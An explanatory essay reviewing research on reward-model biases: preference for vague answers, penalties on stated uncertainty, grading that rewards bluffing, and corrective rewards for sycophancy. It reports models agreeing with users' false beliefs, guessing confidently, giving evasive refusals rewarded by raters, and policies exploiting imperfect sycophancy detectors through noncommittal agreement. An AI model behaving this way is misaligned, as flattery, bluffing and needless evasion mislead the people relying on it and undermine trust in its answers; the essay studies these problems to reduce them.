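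## Vague answers and admitted uncertainty are rated differently

Training can favour a vague reply only if raters, or the reward models trained to predict their choices, don't mark it down for lacking content. Whether they mark it down depends on how it avoids commitment. Reward models often give higher scores to replies that make many broad, hard-to-refute claims. But they penalize replies that admit uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and people tend to rate such replies slightly lower too.

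### Two ways to avoid commitment

Vagueness is a lack of specific content, while stated uncertainty is an admission that the answer may be wrong. A reply can have one without the other, as these invented replies to the investor show.

| | No stated uncertainty | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Don't put in everything, because you'd have nothing left if it closed. | I'm not sure, but I'd guess a 30% chance that it closes within two years. |
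| Vague | Good investments balance finances, goals and relationships. | It's hard to know how these things will go. |

The advice "Take the step that feels right" is vague but contains no hedge, so a penalty on hedging would not discourage it. A preference for vague answers would make it more likely.

### Reward models that prefer the vague reply

The most direct test of vagueness is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), who compared reward models with people on five features of replies: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they built 100 pairs of replies meant to differ only in that feature.

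GPT-4o made each pair by answering a question, rewriting its answer to add the feature, and then rewriting the result to remove it. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For vagueness, the first rewrite had to touch on many aspects of the topic without giving detail, and the second had to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. A specific answer about the benefits of exercise might be that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague answer might be that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

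Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and measured miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model disagreed with the human majority. On vagueness, average miscalibration was above 50%, so the models agreed with people less often than chance. The reward models scored the vague reply higher in about 61% of pairs, while people chose it much less often. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people most on length and vagueness.

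The 61% figure measures how often the vague reply won, but not by how much. Strong optimization amplifies even small differences in reward, so a policy trained hard against these reward models could become vague on more than half of such questions.

The pairs may not have isolated vagueness completely. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific reply is in ordinary prose, while the vague one has eight labelled headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The same reward models preferred the more structured reply in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure, so headings may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

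### How far people share the preference

Three of the paper's authors provided the human judgments on vagueness, because the questions were about research on language processing and needed specialist knowledge. For the other four features, the researchers hired crowdworkers. The three authors agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did on any other feature. But they were experts who knew what the study was about, and they had chosen scientific questions because a preference for vague answers to them would be a clear flaw.

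The gap between reward models and people on vagueness could therefore partly be a gap between reward models and experts. Someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a broad overview from a good answer. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found a similar difference on MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and an AI judge compared the same replies. All three favoured longer and more structured replies, but experts least and the AI judge most. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb.

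Ratings from ordinary users also suggest that specific content is easy to miss. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, in which 1,396 people scored replies from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared only replies to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher.

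They also measured the density of numbers and names in each reply. This had almost no relationship with how factual and informative people found their chosen reply (a standardized association of 0.01), whereas length had a clearer one (0.09). Counting numbers and capitalized words is a crude measure of specificity, and a correlation can't show what caused a rating. Still, a long reply with few specifics could do well on these ratings.

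Replies closer in meaning to the prompt also scored higher, by 3.7 points per standard deviation. Users would mostly want this, since a relevant reply shares its subject with the question. But a reply that only restates the user's view would also be close to the prompt. Li and colleagues found this kind of rephrasing among the evasive patterns in models' replies to unpopular opinions.

Agreement alone did less well than vagueness in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable of two replies only about half the time, and reward models scored it higher slightly less often. AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The crowdworkers were judging replies to other people's opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the result doesn't show which replies the people who held those opinions would have preferred.

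### Why vague claims may escape criticism

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to falsify, so raters penalize them less when they produce training data. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose each specific claim in a reply earns 0.3 points and each vague claim earns 0.2. One specific claim in ten is wrong, and a rater who catches an error takes off 2 points. If raters catch a share d of the errors, a specific claim earns on average

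0.3 − 0.1 × d × 2 = 0.3 − 0.2d

Vague and specific claims earn the same average score when raters catch half of the errors (d = 1/2). Vague claims score higher when raters catch more, and lower when they catch fewer. Under these assumptions, more careful checking favors vagueness, unless raters also give more credit for specific content or the model makes fewer mistakes. Because the advantage of vague claims comes entirely from a higher average score, a risk-neutral policy would become vaguer too.

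The researchers did not test their conjecture, and their data give it little support. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, vagueness was related to human choices in about the same way as in the rewritten pairs. If the original raters had been unusually lenient towards vague replies, the relationship in the training data should have been more favourable to vagueness. The reward models seem to have learned the preference from something else, perhaps features that often accompany vague text.

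The conjecture fits better where a judge checks claims one at a time. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries lost numbers when a reward model checked whether the source supported them. The developers of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, anticipated a similar problem. Their judge compares the individual claims in a caption, so a policy could protect itself by hedging. They therefore multiply the reward by

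exp(−0.1 × max(0, hedges − allowance))

where the allowance grows with the length of the caption. One hedge too many reduces the reward by about 10%, and five too many reduce it by about 39%. A reward for avoiding false claims can thus encourage open hedging, which ordinary preference ratings tend to discourage.

### Retraining on vague counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. For vagueness, they took existing training pairs in which neither reply was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected reply vague. They then trained the reward model further on 1,000 such pairs, in which a good specific reply always beat a vague one. They repeated the procedure separately for each of the other features.

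Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from two features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −23 |
| Jargon | −17 |
| Length | −3 |
| Sycophancy | +4 |
| Structure | +5 |

With 100 pairs per feature, only the first two changes are clearly distinguishable from zero. After retraining, the reward models scored the vague reply higher in about 31% of pairs, down from 61%. When the researchers trained on vagueness, jargon and length together, the figure for vagueness was 38.5%.

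The preference for vagueness is therefore fairly easy to reduce, at least in this test. But GPT-4o wrote the vague replies for both the training pairs and the test, following the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style of vagueness, and a policy could learn a different one. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would make its answers more specific.

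### The penalty on "I'm not sure"

Preference training appears to discourage models from stating uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after RLHF. When asked to indicate their confidence, the models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before RLHF, and certainty more often after it.

To find the cause, they first tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty, and −1.86 for openings that expressed uncertainty.

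Zhou and colleagues then searched the datasets used to train that reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain wording 9% less often than plain wording and 8% less often than wording that stressed certainty. They conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

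The reward model penalized uncertain openings much more than the raters did. It scored plain openings 5.89 higher than uncertain ones, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the plain one should win more than 99% of comparisons. However, the scored texts were fragments with no answer in them, so the reward model may behave differently on complete replies.

The raters' preference for confident wording may also have been partly reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer exam questions, answers with uncertain wording were correct 32% of the time and answers with confident wording 53% of the time. If the same was true of the texts that raters compared, raters may have rejected the uncertain ones because they were more often wrong.

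Another advantage of plain wording is that people treat the answer as certain even when the model hasn't claimed certainty. In an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on answers introduced with a confident phrase about 90% of the time, and on plainly worded answers about as often. When the wording expressed uncertainty, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves.

### A controlled test in 2026

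To separate wording from correctness, researchers can add an expression of uncertainty to an answer already known to be right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models and four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in two versions:

- "The answer is" followed by the answer
- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the same answer

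They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last, since admitting doubt about a wrong answer deserves some credit.

None of the five reward models followed this order. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested fell least, by 9.4 points, though it started with lower accuracy and so had less to lose. The four newer models all fell further, by up to 30.6 points for a small one. In the worst case on school mathematics, a reward model scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only about a quarter of the time.

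The reward models also penalized doubt when it was justified. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, one reward model scored the plain version of the correct answer above a version expressing doubt 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had ranked them incorrectly.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal states over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one, that represents hedging. For any new answer with internal state h, they replace h with

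h − (p · h) p

before the last layer turns it into a score. This deletes the part of the internal state that points along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

After the correction, the accuracy penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer set of comparisons, stayed at 70.1%. In the MMLU example, the reward model now preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% when it had not, so it favoured the hedged version more often where its own judgement was unreliable.

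The same technique failed on agreement with the user. The five reward models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases where a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour agreement with users who were right. A developer could remove the penalty on doubt fairly easily and still have a reward model that favours agreeing with the user.

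AI judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with phrases about confidence, especially phrases that expressed uncertainty.

These tests mostly add stock phrases to short answers to questions whose solutions are known. A reasoned estimate, such as a 30% chance that a restaurant closes, might be rated higher than "I'm not entirely sure". Developers can also reward stated confidence based on whether the answer is correct, but only when the answer can be checked.

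### What ordinary users vote for

People seem to penalize admitted uncertainty only slightly in real conversations. Findeis and colleagues studied 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. An AI annotator decided which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its choices with the votes. Their measure, strength, ranges from −1 to 1 and equals the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the replies differed on the trait.

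| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| Gives more examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |

If every pair of replies had differed on a trait, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the reply with more of it won 55% of the votes, and −0.05 would mean that it won 47.5%. If fewer pairs differed, the preference within those pairs could be stronger. These strengths are correlations, and confident replies may have won partly because they were more often right.

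The preference for examples is some evidence against the idea that people reward empty text, because examples are specific. The penalty on an avoidant tone is also evidence against it, but only for evasion that readers notice.

In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found a similar penalty on open refusal. Phrases such as "I cannot provide" or "I do not have personal opinions" lowered a reply's score by about 2.1 points per standard deviation. Cautious phrases, such as "it is important to note" or advice to consult a professional, had almost no effect. The penalty on refusals was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where some people may have thought a model should not take sides. The study did not measure doubt about the answer itself.

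### When raters rewarded evasion

In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant on separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI*, a paper the company published later that year, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

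*Constitutional AI* was partly an attempt to solve this problem by training an assistant to explain its objections to a harmful request instead of avoiding the subject. A model criticized and revised its own replies according to written principles, and then an AI, instead of crowdworkers, compared replies for harmlessness. When Anthropic later had crowdworkers compare the resulting models, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

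The raters' original choices made sense because they were comparing replies only on harm, and a reply with no content can't help anyone do harm. Chatbot Arena voters, who choose whichever reply they like better, penalize refusals. Whether raters favor evasion therefore depends heavily on what developers ask them to judge. The evasion in the 2022 training was mostly refusal, which users can recognize, rather than supportive text that appears to answer the question.

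### Assured wording with little content

If reward models penalize admitted doubt and favour broad claims, optimization should produce fluent, confident replies with little content and few visible hedges. For the investor, "Good investments balance finances, goals and relationships" should become more likely relative to both "I'm not sure" and a specific warning. Li and colleagues observed something close to this in the warm, generic replies that took no stance.

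Other research suggests that current models rarely hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and another in which they reported about 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. In a third study it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Someone worried about losing their savings might therefore be less likely to get an estimate of the risk.

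Findeis and colleagues compared replies from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025 with those of the publicly released version on the same prompts. The Arena version's replies were almost always longer (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), and they admitted uncertainty very slightly less (−0.03). The researchers didn't have access to the model or its training, so they can't say whether optimizing for votes caused the difference. They also didn't measure whether the longer replies contained more information.

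The finding that reward models favour vague replies comes mainly from one set of 100 technical questions. None of them asked for personal advice or came from a user hoping for support, which are the cases where assured vagueness matters most. None of these studies measured whether ratings vary less for vague replies than for specific ones, so they don't show that vagueness is the less risky choice. A better test would collect repeated ratings of replies to real requests for advice, in all four combinations of specific or vague content with plain or uncertain wording.

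Researchers have begun to test whether corrected reward models change what a policy writes. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjust only the last layer of a reward model. For each new dataset, they choose which features to correct from a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. Policies trained on the adjusted scores were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an AI judge found their quality about the same. The researchers did not report a result for vagueness. If developers removed only the penalty on stated uncertainty, a vague model might add "I'm not sure" to the same empty advice.

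## Rewarding disagreement when the answer can be checked

When someone can check the answer to a question, developers can reward a model for being right instead of for being liked, so the model gains nothing by agreeing with a user's mistake. But marking answers simply right or wrong encourages bluffing, and penalizing agreement can make a model vague or needlessly contrary.

### Scores that favour honest confidence

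Suppose the evidence gives the investor's restaurant an 80% chance of closing within two years. The model states a probability q that it will close, and two years later the developer gives it

reward = 1 − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the restaurant has closed and 0 if it hasn't. The squared error is the Brier score, which dates from 1950.

| Reply | Stated chance of closing | Reward if it closes | Reward if it survives | Average reward |
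|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that it is sure to survive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Stays in the middle | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Overstates the danger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

An honest reply gets the highest average reward, and evasion and exaggeration both reduce it. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest probability gets the best average score. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, with a reward of 1 − |q − outcome| and p = 0.8, honesty would average 0.68 and false certainty 0.80.

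Stating an honest probability is the best choice here only for a risk-neutral model. Staying at 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.75, while the honest reply sometimes gets just 0.36. If the developer subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, the best probability to state would drop from 0.80 to about 0.68. If the developer counted only the worst case, it would be 0.5. Either adjustment to a proper scoring rule therefore brings back the incentive to hedge.

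A reply such as "take the step that feels right" contains no probability to score. The developer has to require a probability or give the lowest reward to replies without one. A grader who treated the vague reply as a probability of 0.5 would give it a score of 0.75, not far below the honest reply's score.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a simpler rule: one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule encourages models to bluff, because "I don't know" also earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. The bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks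 the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p) × L

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering when the model is more than 50% sure, a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75% sure, and a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% sure.

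The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on a test of factual knowledge. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51.

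Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether the grading rule affects which safeguards look worthwhile. Their safeguard has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers are inconsistent. They tested it on four frontier models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every score. On the equivalent penalty scale, Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. When the credit for abstaining was equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so never answering would have scored higher.

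That experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training. It shows which safeguard a developer would adopt under each rule, but not what a model would learn from the rule.

Credit for abstaining can also be too high. A penalty of 9 is equivalent to giving 0.9 points for "I don't know", 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that was 80% sure the restaurant would close would score higher by abstaining, and the investor would get no warning. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, but they acknowledge that users rarely mention a confidence threshold in real conversations.

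### Training on correctness and confidence together

A developer can avoid fixing a threshold by having the model state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

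Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. Under the combined reward, that answer averages 0.36 and the wrong one still gets 0.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it replaced the squared error, the honest 60% answer would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the deliberate error would again score higher. This happens because the logarithmic score's penalties have no limit. Damani and colleagues proved that the method works with any proper rule whose scores are bounded, as long as correctness has enough weight.

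They trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

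| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. With a version trained on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was almost unchanged. When the researchers only prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error fell much less, from 0.37 to 0.34.

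On unfamiliar datasets, a calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee useful information, since a model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% for every question and be perfectly calibrated. The researchers therefore measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the training task, the model scored 0.69 when trained with the combined reward and 0.50 with the right-or-wrong reward.

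The loss of accuracy can be greater on hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the same combined reward to a newer Qwen model. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, calibration error fell from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy also fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. The competition has only 30 problems, and average accuracy over five sets of problems fell much less, from 57.4% to 56.5%.

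Ma and colleagues trace the loss to a conflict between the two goals during training. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers more likely also makes the model more confident. If the model is already overconfident, it needs to become less confident to be better calibrated. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible policy, not how training reaches it.

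To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues split each response into a solution and a stated confidence. The reward for correctness updates only the solution, and the reward for calibration updates only the confidence. On the AIME, the method reached 41.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.188.

Their calibration reward uses the absolute error, which is not a proper score for a single right-or-wrong outcome. They reduce the problem by comparing the stated confidence with a weighted average of whether this attempt was right and the share of eight attempts that were right, but the reward can still favor overstating confidence. If the two had equal weight, a model that was right 80% of the time but couldn't tell its good attempts from its bad ones would score best by stating 90% confidence.

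All these methods also depend on the model trying different levels of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it states 95% in every attempt at a question, training cannot reward it for stating 60%. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combined reward and also tries to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

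Damani, Ma and their colleagues used questions that had an answer key, and their prompts included no user with an opinion. Their results show that training can make a model state its confidence more honestly, but not whether it would still do so when talking to an eager investor. A developer could test this by asking about past restaurants whose success or failure is on record, and adding a hopeful friend of the owner to each prompt.

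### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing

Human ratings also capture tone and clarity, so developers may want to keep them and correct only their bias towards agreement. Besides their covariance theorem on when training increases agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues derived such a correction. In their correction, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false view.

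To find the right size for λ, let a be the share of the reference policy's replies that agree with the false view. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those replies, and M₀ the same average over the corrections. Ordinary training changes the odds of agreement from a/(1 − a) to

(a × M₁) / ((1 − a) × M₀)

Subtracting λ from the reward of each agreeing reply multiplies M₁ by exp(−λ/β). The odds return to their starting value when M₁ × exp(−λ/β) = M₀, which gives

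λ = β × ln(M₁/M₀)

If M₁ is smaller than M₀, training already reduces agreement, the formula gives a negative number, and the developer sets λ to zero.

If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction, the penalty λ is 0.5 for any β. At a β of 0.1, training without the penalty would raise a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 98%, while training with it leaves the rate at 30%. When scores vary within each group, λ depends on β. In the earlier case, every agreeing reply scores 1, one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. The penalty should then be about 0.4 at a β of 2. At a β of 0.5 it should be zero, because the few excellent corrections already lead training to favor correcting.

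Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty makes the smallest change that keeps agreement from rising. Among all policies that agree with the false view no more often than the reference policy, it produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the result of ordinary training. That divergence can come from a change in the share of agreeing replies, or from changes in relative probabilities among agreeing replies or among the others. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply, so it leaves those relative probabilities alone, and it lowers the share of agreement only as far as the limit requires. The policy keeps everything else it learned from human ratings, such as which corrections are clearest.

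The guarantee is only that training won't increase agreement, so a model that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards. The proof also requires a perfect detector of agreement and a separate λ for each prompt, which the researchers consider too much computation at scale. They suggest using a single λ that keeps agreement from rising on average.

A single λ can keep the average agreement rate steady while the rates on individual prompts change greatly. Suppose agreement scores 0.2 higher than disagreement on one prompt and 0.8 higher on a second, β is 0.1, and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on both. A λ of about 0.68 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement falls below 1% on the first prompt and rises to about 60% on the second.

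Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They say researchers still need to measure whether such a small correction preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder methods do.

### An earlier test with a probe

A similar penalty reduced sycophancy in an experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal state, to recognize sycophantic replies. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, after scaling the score so that it varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across replies to the same request.

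The researchers asked a model for feedback on 300 poems. Each request came in three versions, in which the user gave no opinion, said they really liked the poem, or said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when they gave none. The researchers took the percentage of poems with more positive feedback when the user liked them and subtracted the percentage when the user disliked them. The difference is near zero if opinions have no effect and 100 percentage points if the feedback follows them completely.

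Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 candidates. As the number of candidates increased, the gap between liked and disliked poems grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty. Shapira and colleagues cite this as support for a single penalty, but the experiment differs from their proposal because a poem has no answer key and the penalty applied to signs of sycophancy on every prompt, not only where the user was wrong.

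The test also can't distinguish a model that judges consistently from one that always avoids judging. A model that told every user "this poem will speak to different readers in different ways" would have a gap near zero.

One of their examples suggests that the probe might even favour such replies. Asked whether it is better to keep one's true values or adapt them to avoid conflict, a model recommended keeping them. The probe gave its lowest sycophancy scores to phrases such as "authenticity" and "true to your values". Papadatos and Freedman take this as a sign that the probe works, since those phrases belong to the non-sycophantic answer. But the probe may be responding to words about integrity. If so, it would also give a low sycophancy score to a reply that told the investor to stay true to their values.

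### How a penalty can produce vagueness

Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector may not reliably distinguish neutrality from soft endorsement, because people often convey a position indirectly or through what they leave out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

An invented example shows how this could create noncommittal agreement. Suppose the user's view is false, and human raters score open agreement 1, vague support 0.9 and a correction 0.5. The three kinds of reply start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. The developer sets λ by the formula above, using a detector that counts vague support either as neutral or as agreement.

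| Training | Open agreement | Vague support | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| No penalty | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Penalty, vague support counted as neutral | 33% | 65% | 1% |
| Penalty, vague support counted as agreement | 49% | 18% | 33% |

If the detector counts vague support as neutral, the penalty keeps open agreement from rising, as the developer intended. But nearly all the replies that would have openly agreed become vague support instead, and corrections stay rare. The developer's measure of sycophancy would not show a problem.

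Counting vague support as agreement protects corrections, but it may also penalize an honest "I don't know." It may be better to reward the correction itself. With an answer key, a grader can check whether a reply states the right answer, which a vague reply doesn't. Nobody has yet tested this approach on noncommittal agreement.

### Contradicting users who are right

A penalty that covers every prompt can make a model contradict users who are right. Suppose ratings give a reply 0.3 extra for being correct and 0.5 extra for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, agreement leads by 0.2. When the user is right, agreement is also correct and leads by 0.8. With a β of 0.1 and a policy that starts by agreeing half the time, training leads to these rates:

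| Penalty on all agreement | Agrees with users who are wrong | Agrees with users who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | Under 0.1% | 12% |

A penalty of 0.5 cancels the raters' bias and leaves the reward for correctness, but a penalty of 1 makes the model disagree even with users who are right. A developer who tested only on mistaken users would choose the penalty of 1 because it gives the lowest rate of agreement.

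This is an inference from the formula, but Fein and colleagues found a similar side effect when they tried correcting reward models for agreement. The corrected models were less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues propose applying the penalty only to false views. This avoids the problem in the reward but not fully in the policy, because the prompt doesn't include the label "false," which only the developer has during training. A model that can't tell whether a user is right can only learn how often users in the training data were right. If nine in ten were wrong, contradicting everyone would usually get a higher reward.

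A model can also reasonably give the user's opinion some weight, since people often have information that the model lacks. Suppose the model's own evidence favours "false" over "true" by two to one, and people with the user's experience are three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. The odds are now three to two that the user is right, and a model that ignored the user's view would give the less likely answer. An opinion based on liking a friend's restaurant is much weaker evidence than one based on having read its accounts.

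### What a balanced test set needs

A test of well-grounded disagreement should ask the model the same question in three versions: one where the user states a wrong answer, one where the user states the right answer and one where the user gives no opinion. The version with no opinion shows how the model answers when the user's view can't influence it. If users are right and wrong equally often, a model can't succeed by always agreeing or always objecting.

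The test should also count replies that take no position separately. The table shows four simple policies on questions with a known answer.

| Policy | Agrees with users who are wrong | Agrees with users who are right | Takes no position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always contradicts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always vague | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores the user and is right 80% of the time | 20% | 80% | 0% |

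If policies were scored only on how rarely they agree with mistaken users, the contrarian and vague policies would tie for the best score, ahead of the only policy that gives useful answers.

The wording of a training prompt must not reveal whether the user is right. In the prompts that Shapira and colleagues used, the user's suggestion is always wrong and sometimes hesitant. That suits their study, but a model trained on such prompts could learn to reject whatever a hesitant user suggests. A balanced training set needs both hesitant and confident users who are right in some prompts and wrong in others.

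The same applies to follow-up challenges. A model that is asked "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers can learn to back down every time, and one that is asked only after right answers can learn never to back down. A good test challenges both right and wrong answers, and measures how often the model keeps the right ones and corrects the wrong ones. It also needs some questions that the available evidence can't settle. Scoring the model's stated probabilities on these gives it credit for justified doubt and takes credit away for confident objections it can't support.

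## Rewarding disagreement when no answer key exists

People ask chatbots many questions whose answers nobody can check, including requests for advice and questions about moral conflicts and policy disputes. In the experiment for *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 200 people read posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and judged whether the poster was in the wrong. When the top comment and a language model had both blamed the poster, participants still judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. A developer can't reward the correct verdict on such posts, but can decide what a good reply looks like and find a training signal that favours it over an empty one.

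### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies ask for candour. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted future models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The investor's belief that the restaurant is sure to survive is an unsupported premise.

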